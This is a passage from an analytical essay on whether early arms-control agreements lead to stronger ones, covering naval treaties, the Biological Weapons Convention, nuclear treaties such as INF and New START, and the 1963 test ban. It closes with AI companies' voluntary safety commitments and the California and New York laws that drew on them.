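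Competition moved to cruisers, the next size down. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number, and the navies were soon building cruisers of that size. A conference in 1927 failed to limit the number because the US and Britain wanted different kinds of cruiser. In the London treaty of 1930, the US, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, though France and Italy refused the new limits. Designers then found gaps in this treaty too. It was strictest about cruisers with 8-inch guns, so Japan and the US designed large ones with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. The treaty also exempted most warships under 600 tons, and Japan loaded torpedo boats of that size with so many weapons that one capsized in 1934.

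Substitution of this kind made the limits less valuable, but the navies still spent less on large warships. The series ended because Japan left. Many Japanese officers had resented the lower ratio since 1922, and the 1930 treaty extended a version of it to more ships. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through, and the treaty's opponents took over the navy's leadership. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The US, Britain and France signed another treaty in 1936, but it limited the size of ships but not their number, and it let members exceed the limits if an outsider did. In 1938 they used that clause to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

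The Washington treaty helped lead to the London one by supplying the ratios and a reason to meet again. But the London treaty limited navies further, which gave its Japanese opponents a cause. How much that mattered compared with the Depression and the Japanese army's conquest of Manchuria is hard to say, and Coe and Vaynman attribute Japan's departure to political change. The unequal ratio probably made the treaties easier to attack. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

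### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Joining required little of either superpower. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and a Soviet government that meant to keep its own could sign without giving anything up. In Kydd's terms, signing therefore did not show whether a state was trustworthy.

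The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the US had no agreed way to check this. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

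Members of the convention later tried to add checks. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, though many never did, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits. In July 2001 the US rejected the draft, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose commercial secrets and defences against biological attack. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no permanent verification system.

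An article in War on the Rocks puts the blame partly on politics, including a dispute over export controls, and partly on the technology. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe treat these as separate problems in *Dual Use Deception*. Inspectors have to look harder to find a violation when a weapon closely resembles civilian equipment, and they see more secrets in the process if the weapon is also deeply integrated into the civilian economy or the armed forces.

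Demanding inspections in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention might have meant no ban at all. The convention gave later negotiators a legal rule and a regular place to meet, but it did not make inspections easier to agree on. Although the Soviet violation made inspections seem more necessary, it also raised doubts that they would work, because it suggested that a very large weapons programme could be hidden inside ordinary industry.

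### Why inspections can defeat an agreement

The American objection of 2001 is an example of what Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control, which is that inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base, so states seldom allow such access. Most explanations of arms races stress the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side look, and neither side would need to trust the other if every violation came to light at once.

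In one model of arms agreements, a state might arm in secret while another watches it. An agreement saves both states the costs of a race or a war, and the watching state can use part of that saving to reward the other for restraint, for instance by conceding something in a dispute. Suppose the agreement saves the two states 5 points in total. Secret arming costs 1 point and has a one-in-five chance of success in any period, and success is worth 20 points. The expected gain from cheating is then (20 ÷ 5) − 1 = 3 points.

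A state that cheats loses the reward if its arming succeeds, because the new weapons soon become obvious, or if the attempt fails but the other side detects it. If the chance of detection is *d*, the cheating state loses the reward with probability 0.2 + 0.8*d*. The reward must therefore be at least 3/(0.2 + 0.8*d*) to deter cheating, and the watching state keeps the rest of the 5 points.

| Chance of detection (*d*) | Reward needed to deter cheating | Left for the watching state |
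|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.8 | Nothing: no agreement possible |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

If satellites and spies can achieve a detection chance of 0.5 or more, the two states can reach an agreement without inspections. If not, inspections have to raise the figure, but they may also give the watching state an advantage in a later war or arms race. It will keep the agreement only if that advantage is worth no more than the amount in the last column. Inspections that raise detection to 0.9 are workable if what they reveal is worth 1 point to the watching state, but not if it is worth 3. Making them less intrusive would reveal less, but it would also shrink the watching state's share. When what inspectors learn is too valuable at every useful level of access, no design works. (The numbers are illustrative. They leave out the discount that Coe and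 Vaynman apply to later payoffs, and any direct loss to the inspected state from being exposed.)

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except violations, states could always find a workable agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. In Kydd's account, by contrast, progress depends on learning about a partner's motives. The model also suggests one reason a series may stall after a good start. Negotiators naturally begin with weapons they can monitor from outside, and success with those is little evidence that they could agree on weapons that require inspectors.

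### The evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the INF talks

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors at certain sites. The office that had hidden the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Meanwhile, the US was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

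In the 1920s and 1930s, governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so France insisted on inspections. These were feasible, since the victors of the First World War had inspected Germany with some success. But British ministers feared that inspectors would discover Britain's shortage of supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

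The INF talks come closest to an experiment, because the weapons and the two countries stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the US proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections in their own factories either. In the second round, they proposed permanent monitoring at a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence rather than vital secrets, and the two sides then agreed.

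However, the Soviet Union also had a new leader by the second round. Coe and Vaynman similarly compare a failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers with the successful SALT I talks. They credit better satellites for the later success, but the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missiles by then. In both comparisons, a political change could explain much of the difference.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests asking why adversaries do or do not negotiate before asking how to enforce an agreement. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, likewise explains Cold War arms control politically, as a tool the superpowers used to contain challenges to their shared dominance. Another political explanation is that domestic hawks block agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can do so only because the inspections each side will tolerate are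 too weak to satisfy the other side's sceptics.

Their model also assumes that both sides know everything relevant except whether one of them is secretly arming. Real rivals may disagree about who would win a race, and a government that expects to win will demand terms the other considers absurd. A state's stated reasons are also hard to rely on as evidence, because a government that intends to cheat would cite military secrecy too. The Iraqi recordings are valuable because officials were speaking in private. Coe and Vaynman study only three groups of cases, although they note that these races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries.

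### How the nuclear treaties ended

The theory is better at explaining why agreements are rare than why existing ones end. Satellites could verify much of SALT II, which Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979. Some senators worried about cheating, especially after the US lost its listening posts near Soviet test sites in the Iranian revolution. But the immediate cause of the treaty's failure was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, after which Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. Even without ratification, both governments said they would respect the limits, and they began new talks on nuclear missiles by the end of 1981. They largely kept to the limits until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned them, citing Soviet violations.

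President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because he wanted defences against missiles from countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea and Iran, and considered the technology ready to deploy. He was not responding to cheating. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration had several aims when it negotiated the treaty, including disarmament, stability and military advantage. Mixed aims make it easier to win support for an agreement at the start, but a later government may care about only one of them.

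The withdrawal also damaged other agreements. Russia had accepted START II, a 1993 treaty banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles, on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Other damage took longer to appear. The two countries were still able to sign New START in 2010, but in 2018 President Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, as an answer to American missile defences. New START did not cover all of these weapons, and American officials later gave that as a reason for wanting a different treaty.

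The INF Treaty ended after a dispute about cheating that neither side could settle. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range. Russia denied this and accused the US of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, although they might not have caught the missile. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display, but observers cannot tell a missile's range by looking at it, and American officials stayed away. The US left the treaty that August. It had another reason to leave, since China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

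Coe and Vaynman assume that a state responds promptly when it detects a violation. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington tends instead to keep to an agreement long after opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. The five years between the public accusation and the withdrawal give this some support. But a government may also have good reason to stay in a treaty while a violation is small, because leaving frees the other side to build as many missiles as it likes.

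New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, had inspections that both countries used for nine years. They paused in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, though it promised to respect the limits. Both countries had accepted the design of the inspections, but an unrelated dispute over Ukraine kept them from resuming.

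The treaty's coverage had also become a problem. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years without conditions. Some American experts had wanted a shorter extension, tied to talks on short-range weapons and Russia's new systems, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. By 2026 the American under secretary of state for arms control was calling Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia's suspension had already made the treaty unworkable, according to RFE/RL. He also said that true arms control was impossible without China (quoted in Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

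Most of these treaties let members leave in an orderly way but had no test for whether the agreement had achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight sets of agreements, including the Washington naval treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. None had criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mainly covered a state that wanted to leave before the parties had achieved their purpose.

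### What has replaced New START

As of December 2026, no treaty has replaced New START. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to its main limits informally for a year. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the day before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said it had received no formal reply. Officials from both countries reportedly discussed a six-month understanding. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the US did, and that he expected the US to do so for the foreseeable future.

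This resembles the period after SALT II failed, when both sides held back without a treaty in force, except that they now have less information. Putin's offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Without inspections, neither side can count the warheads on the other's missiles, and either could add more.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the declaration could be a starting point but that he saw no grounds to expect talks soon, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров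 по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

The declaration is a shallow agreement, and much of it is not new. The three governments, with Britain and France, had already affirmed in 2022 that nobody can win a nuclear war. The same five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China's participation in the summit was unusual, but China still rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 620 warheads, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, while the US and Russia together hold about 90 per cent of the world's roughly 12,000.

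### Conditions for a series to last

The table lists conditions that appear to matter, based on these failures, and the cases where the lack of each one did visible damage. The naval treaties count as one case.

| Condition | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The limits cover what the parties could build instead | Naval treaties; New START | 2 |
| Inspections can catch cheating without exposing too much else | Biological Weapons Convention; interwar armies and air forces; Iraq | 3 |
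| The parties have an agreed way to settle accusations | Biological Weapons Convention; INF Treaty | 2 |
| The parties can adjust when an outsider becomes a threat | Naval treaties after Japan left; ABM Treaty; INF Treaty; New START | 4 |
| Support survives a change of leadership | Naval treaties; ABM Treaty | 2 |
| Quarrels over other matters do not halt the agreement | SALT II; New START | 2 |

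Four cases support the condition about outsiders, more than any other condition, but three of them are American decisions about nuclear treaties with Moscow, and two of those concern China. China was not a party to START I or to New START, which the US and Russia signed in 2010, and its absence became a serious obstacle only as its forces grew. Two rivals can therefore make an agreement without a third, but they may later need a way to bring the third in or to revise their own limits.

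All these cases are failures, so they cannot show how often agreements survive the same problems. The NPT is still in force, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced that it was leaving. However, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* records that the treaty's review conference ended without a consensus document in May 2026, for the third time in a row.

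## Does the first agreement cause the next, or take its place?

Even when the agreements in a series last, their order does not show that one led to the next. Two governments whose relations are improving may sign a small agreement now and a larger one three years later, but they might have signed the larger one without the first.

Imagine 100 pairs of rivals. In 50 pairs, relations are improving: 80 per cent sign an early agreement and 50 per cent later sign a stronger one. In the other 50, relations are poor, and the figures are 20 per cent and 10 per cent. Suppose that within each group, signing the early agreement doesn't change a pair's chance of signing the later one.

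| | Pairs | Later sign a stronger agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed an early agreement | 50 | 21 (42%) |
| Did not sign one | 50 | 9 (18%) |

In these totals, early agreements appear to have more than doubled the chance of stronger ones, though they had no effect. Totals can also hide a real effect if early agreements are most common between the most dangerous rivals. That could happen because governments sometimes sign early agreements out of fear after a crisis, as Washington and Moscow did with the hotline.

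Historians can look for something in the later agreement that came from the earlier one, such as the INF monitors who stayed on at Votkinsk to work under START I. Such a link shows that the earlier agreement contributed, but not that the later one would have failed without it. This method is even less useful for detecting crowding out, in which a weak agreement satisfies the demand for a strong one, because the stronger agreement is never written and there are no links to trace.

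### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray concludes that arms control has never worked because it never can. Bauer's *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* summarises the paradox: arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Gray argues that states most need limits on their weapons when they have serious reasons to fight, but those reasons also make them unwilling to give up weapons they may have to use. States with no serious quarrel can easily agree on limits, but they were unlikely to fight each other anyway.

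If this is right, a series of arms agreements results from better relations and does little to improve them. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) adds that Americans are especially likely to miss this, because they tend to assume that an adversary shares their goals and so patient reasoning will produce a deal.

The weakest premise is that states want limits less when they have more reason to fight. This holds for a state that wants to conquer its neighbour, but not for two states in a stag hunt, which arm because each fears the other. They may be close to war and still both prefer a limit that both keep. Even bitter enemies can share an interest in not starting a war by accident. Bauer also thinks arms control arguably remains useful, perhaps because it now includes softer measures such as information exchanges.

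The paradox is also hard to test. A defender can explain the INF Treaty by saying that Gorbachev had already changed Soviet aims, so the treaty was possible only because it had become less necessary. Defenders can make the same argument about any successful agreement. Testing the claim would require measuring how hostile two states are without relying on whether they have reached an agreement.

Gray's view still fits part of the nuclear record, since the deepest cuts followed a change of Soviet leader. But a political change that starts a series of agreements may not explain everything that follows. American officials still had doubts about Gorbachev in 1989, and they judged him partly by what he had done under earlier agreements.

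### What good compliance proves

Scholars who are more hopeful about agreements often point out that states generally keep them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of what critics call the managerial school, argue that deliberate cheating is rare. In their view, most violations happen because a treaty is ambiguous, a government lacks the means to comply, or circumstances change. They therefore favour clarifying the rules, helping governments comply and making behaviour easier to observe over punishment, which is costly and can set off rounds of retaliation that do more damage than the original breach. If they are right, rivals could move from small agreements to large ones without much enforcement.

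Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what it proves. They compare the managerial scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose what their treaties require, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break.

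To judge a treaty, then, we need to know its depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. To show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, Downs and colleagues imagine two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and are considering equal cuts. As the cuts get deeper, both countries gain more from the treaty, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

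The SALT I freeze fits this account, and so does SALT II. SALT II required real reductions in launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985. Each side's total weapons, including the cruise missiles the treaty allowed on bombers, could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence of how governments would treat a demanding limit.

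The INF Treaty and START I are harder to reconcile with the argument, because both required large cuts and neither provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only compared with the plans of a Soviet political system that was disappearing. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to refute in the same way that Gray's is, since they can dismiss any seemingly deep agreement without enforcement by saying that it was not really deep.

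Downs and colleagues are more persuasive about trade, where rules became stricter over several decades. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also made rulings binding unless every member voted to reject them. Downs and colleagues do not think governments would have accepted the stricter rules without this stronger enforcement.

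Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly every owner complied, although the equipment was expensive. The managerial explanation is that inspectors can check a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both probably mattered, because ports can't detain ships for violations that go undetected, and owners have little reason to fear inspections that carry no penalty.

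The same treaty can also change what states would do without it. In the tariff example, the temptation to cheat is fixed for any given cut, but an early agreement may reduce it, as the Montreal Protocol did by encouraging research on substitutes for CFCs. Long before Dugoua's work on those substitutes, Downs and colleagues cited analysts who thought the protocol merely recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. They do accept the general point, arguing that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

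Their argument therefore does not rule out positive feedback. A shallow agreement could still make a deep one more likely, but the deep one may need penalties that the shallow one did not.

### Do agreements spread from one pair of countries to another?

The best statistical evidence that agreements lead to further ones comes from the political scientist Brandon Kinne, who looks at how each country's treaties affect its dealings with other countries. In *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (2013), he analysed 1,709 bilateral agreements from the Second World War to 1980. They covered commodity trade, science, fisheries, and military matters other than alliances.

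Ordinary statistical methods treat each pair of countries as independent of the others, so they assume that an agreement between one pair has no effect on whether another pair signs one. Kinne instead simulated a network that grows one agreement at a time. At each step, a country proposes an agreement to whichever partner would benefit it most, and the other accepts only if it benefits too. The computer adjusts the weight that countries give to trade, distance, military power and existing agreements until the simulated networks resemble the real one.

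In the resulting estimates, two countries were 73 per cent more likely to make an agreement for each additional partner they shared. With five shared partners, an agreement was about 15 times as likely as with none. The increase for each shared partner was 76 per cent for military agreements, 121 per cent for scientific ones and nearly 300 per cent for fisheries. A country with many agreements also attracted more, though each one added only about 5 per cent. A version of the model that used only existing agreements predicted new ones better than any combination of the other factors. Given one pair that signed and one that did not, it would rate the signing pair as more likely to sign about 90 per cent of the time.

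Kinne suggests two reasons for this. First, outsiders can learn something from an agreement about a country's reliability and the terms it will accept. The Soviet Union signed cultural exchange agreements with Belgium, Norway, France and Britain in 1956 and 1957, and the US followed in 1958. Second, an agreement can create a problem that calls for another one. When Japan restricted Chinese fishing boats under an agreement that took effect in 2000, many of them moved into Korean waters. South Korea pressed for its own agreement with China, which came into force a year later and did not depend on an increase in trust.

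Kinne (2018) tries harder to separate cause from coincidence in a second study, *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*. It covers agreements from 1980 to 2010 that set up routine military cooperation, such as joint exercises, research and the exchange of secrets, but don't commit countries to defend each other. This time Kinne compared each pair of countries with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as geography.

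He then separated pairs that had never signed such an agreement from pairs that had, much like a placebo test. If a country attracted partners because its army was improving, that should attract second agreements as well as first ones. If partners were instead learning about the country from its agreements with others, those agreements should matter much less to partners that had already dealt with it directly.

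The results followed the second pattern. Among pairs of countries with no earlier agreement, the predicted chance of signing rose from about 25 per cent with the fewest shared partners to nearly 75 per cent with a moderate number. Among pairs that had already signed, shared partners made no clear difference. Shared partners also mattered less where two countries had exchanged ambassadors or belonged to many of the same organisations, which gave them other ways to learn about each other. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because the method leaves out pairs that never signed. Across all pairs, the chance of signing in any one year was very low.

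The placebo test cannot rule out every common cause. Many formerly communist countries turned towards the West in the early 1990s. One of them might have signed with Germany, then France, then Italy, for the same reason each time. It would gain shared partners just before each new agreement, but they would not have caused it. A turn like this would matter much more for first agreements than for later ones, so it would produce the pattern Kinne found. He controls for trade, democracy, voting at the United Nations and ties to NATO, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

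Kinne's studies count signatures and don't measure how much the agreements required, and the second study does not estimate the effect of a pair's first agreement on its next. In the earlier example, the findings are evidence about whether Cedar will sign with Birch after both have signed with Alder. They are weaker evidence on what rivals usually want to know, which is whether Alder and Birch will go on to limit their training. Major powers that have watched each other for decades also probably learn relatively little from each other's treaties with third countries.

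### When a small measure satisfies people

Kinne's data consist of agreements that countries signed, so they cannot show how many stronger agreements a weak one prevented. Experiments can come closer to testing this effect by offering some people a weak measure and others none, then asking both groups about a stronger one.

In 2019, three behavioural scientists tested whether offering a weak climate policy reduces support for a strong one. The strong policy was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon. The weak one was a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The researchers offered 201 people either the tax alone or a choice of the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the first group, 70 per cent supported the tax, compared with 55 per cent in the second, even though the second group could support both policies. A repetition with 800 people found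 a smaller drop of about 8 points, which was not statistically significant in either of its two versions.

The effect seems to depend on people seeing the weak measure as an answer to the same problem, rather than on a dislike of adopting two policies at once. To test this, the researchers offered some of another 802 people a nudge unrelated to climate, which enrolled workers in a pension plan. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 per cent with the pension nudge but fell from 45 to 26 per cent with the energy nudge.

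Expertise only partly prevented the nudge from lowering support for the tax. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76 per cent supported the tax when asked about it first, compared with 59 per cent when asked about the nudge first.

The last experiment is the most useful for anyone designing an early agreement. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when the tax came first and 60 per cent when the nudge did. But when participants were told that the nudge would do little about total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72 per cent, while support for the nudge hardly changed. Support for the tax also recovered when they were told that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. People were apparently willing to support both measures as long as they weren't led to think that the nudge was enough.

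Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied a closer parallel to an agreement between rivals. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies that had voluntarily reduced their environmental harm. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In a 2017 version, they reported an effect only when nearly all companies did.

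This finding complicates the case for wide membership. Including every company removes the fear that an outsider will overtake the rest, but it makes a weak agreement look more like a solution. Companies may know this. Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), suggests that firms sometimes go beyond what the law requires to prevent stricter rules. The same suspicion applies to AI companies' voluntary pledges. In the model from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation reduces administrative costs but causes delays.

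*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) sets out the rival hypothesis that companies increase support for a law when they change their practices, because the change draws attention to a problem. A company that has already paid to change may also want a law that requires its competitors to do the same.

The experiments show that crowding out can happen, but they measured people's opinions about hypothetical choices within minutes of presenting them. They could not show what people would think after watching a weak measure fail for five years, or whether a legislature would have acted on the lost support. They also tested the public and officials, not the parties to an agreement. Two rivals may learn to trust each other through a small agreement while their citizens lose interest in a larger one, so evidence for either effect does not rule out the other.

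### The test ban that both sides claim

The 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground tests, may have had both effects. Supporters of gradual agreements see it as the beginning of nuclear arms control, while critics say it made a complete ban seem less urgent.

The numbers of tests give the critics a good start:

| | 1953–1962 | 1964–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US | about 270 | about 390 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 170 |
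| Total | about 490 | about 560 |

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests in the ten years after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than in the ten years before, and about two thirds of all their tests came after the treaty. The later tests were all underground, and engineers used them to develop smaller warheads, including ones that let a single missile strike several targets.

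But the table cannot show how many tests there would have been without the treaty. The earlier decade included the moratorium that began in 1958, but also about 175 tests in 1962, its last year, more than twice as many as in any later year. The US had begun to move its testing underground before the treaty, and more than half of its 1962 tests were underground. The Soviet Union had held only two underground tests by then, so the treaty required it to change more, and its testing fell.

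The treaty's depth also depends on what people wanted from it. It required little of weapons designers, who could continue most of their work underground. For people worried about fallout it was much deeper, because the US, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but on a far smaller scale.

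Fallout had made opposition to nuclear testing a popular cause. Parents in the 1950s learned that radioactive strontium from the tests was reaching their children's teeth through milk. After the 1963 treaty, much of the protest faded. In American polls, the share of people who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by the mid-1960s. The treaty may have been one reason, but the crises over Berlin and Cuba had also passed, and the Vietnam War was drawing protesters away.

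The politics of ratification also favoured more testing. To satisfy the military and doubtful senators, Kennedy promised to pursue a vigorous programme of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories strong, and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union cheated. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Securing the early agreement thus left opponents of a complete ban with a written commitment to underground testing, which such a ban would stop.

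Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests until 1996. By then the Cold War was over and the US had not tested for four years, so it is hard to credit a treaty from 1963 with much of the result. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

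Several observations would help to show whether the 1963 treaty was a step towards a complete ban or a substitute for one:

| Observation | Expected from a step | Expected from a substitute | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure for a complete ban | Continues or grows | Falls soon after the treaty | Fell, but other causes were at work |
| Underground testing | Stays on its earlier course | Rises above it | Rose, but the US had already begun to move underground |
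| Positions on inspection | Move closer | Stay apart | The Soviet Union first accepted on-site military inspections without a right of refusal in 1986, under a new leader |
| Later negotiators' use of the treaty | Reuse its methods and institutions | Find little to reuse | Reused its wording and its promise of further talks, but it had created no inspectors |

The French tests are a useful comparison for the first row. Protest in the South Pacific grew while France was still testing in the open air, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. This supports the idea that visible fallout kept up the pressure and that a treaty removing it would reduce the pressure. But when France resumed underground tests in 1995, protests spread around the world. People could evidently object to tests that produced no fallout over their homes, so the quiet of the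 late 1960s was not inevitable.

The partial ban could have taken the place of a complete one only if a complete one was available, and in the summer of 1963 the most likely alternative was no treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev had not been far apart on inspections, but Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer by the time of the Moscow talks, and many senators who accepted the partial ban would have opposed a complete one. The critics have a stronger case about the following decade, when the lack of fallout and the promise of more underground tests both made a complete ban harder to win.

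Better evidence would come from early agreements that narrowly succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to the rivals' relations, such as a leader's illness or a few votes in a legislature. Rivals that narrowly reached an agreement would otherwise be similar to those that narrowly missed one, so it would be hard to attribute a difference in what they signed later to relations that were already improving. There are probably too few such cases among nuclear powers to compare, but there may be enough among the thousands of lesser agreements that Kinne counted.

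## Have AI companies' voluntary promises led to binding rules?

Lawmakers have reused parts of AI companies' voluntary promises to governments, sometimes closely. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. By the end of 2025, the governors of California and New York had signed laws covering some of the same issues, and the European Union had a detailed code. But the most demanding promise, not to build a model whose risks the company cannot control, appears only in the European code.

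### From the White House to Seoul

In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called the companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders test them, share information about risks, and publish a report on each significant new model. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy a model. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

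At first the promises applied only to models more powerful than anything on the market, so they did not cover the next model from a company still catching up with its rivals. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House extended the promises to any model more powerful than the company's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Apple joined in July 2024.

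Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic said it would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

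At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, eight months after one company had begun the practice on its own. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

### What the laws kept and what they dropped

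California's SB 53 was the first American state law on the safety of frontier AI. Its preamble, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), says that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting enough. The preamble to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same sentence. Legislators in both states cited the voluntary frameworks as a reason to require them.

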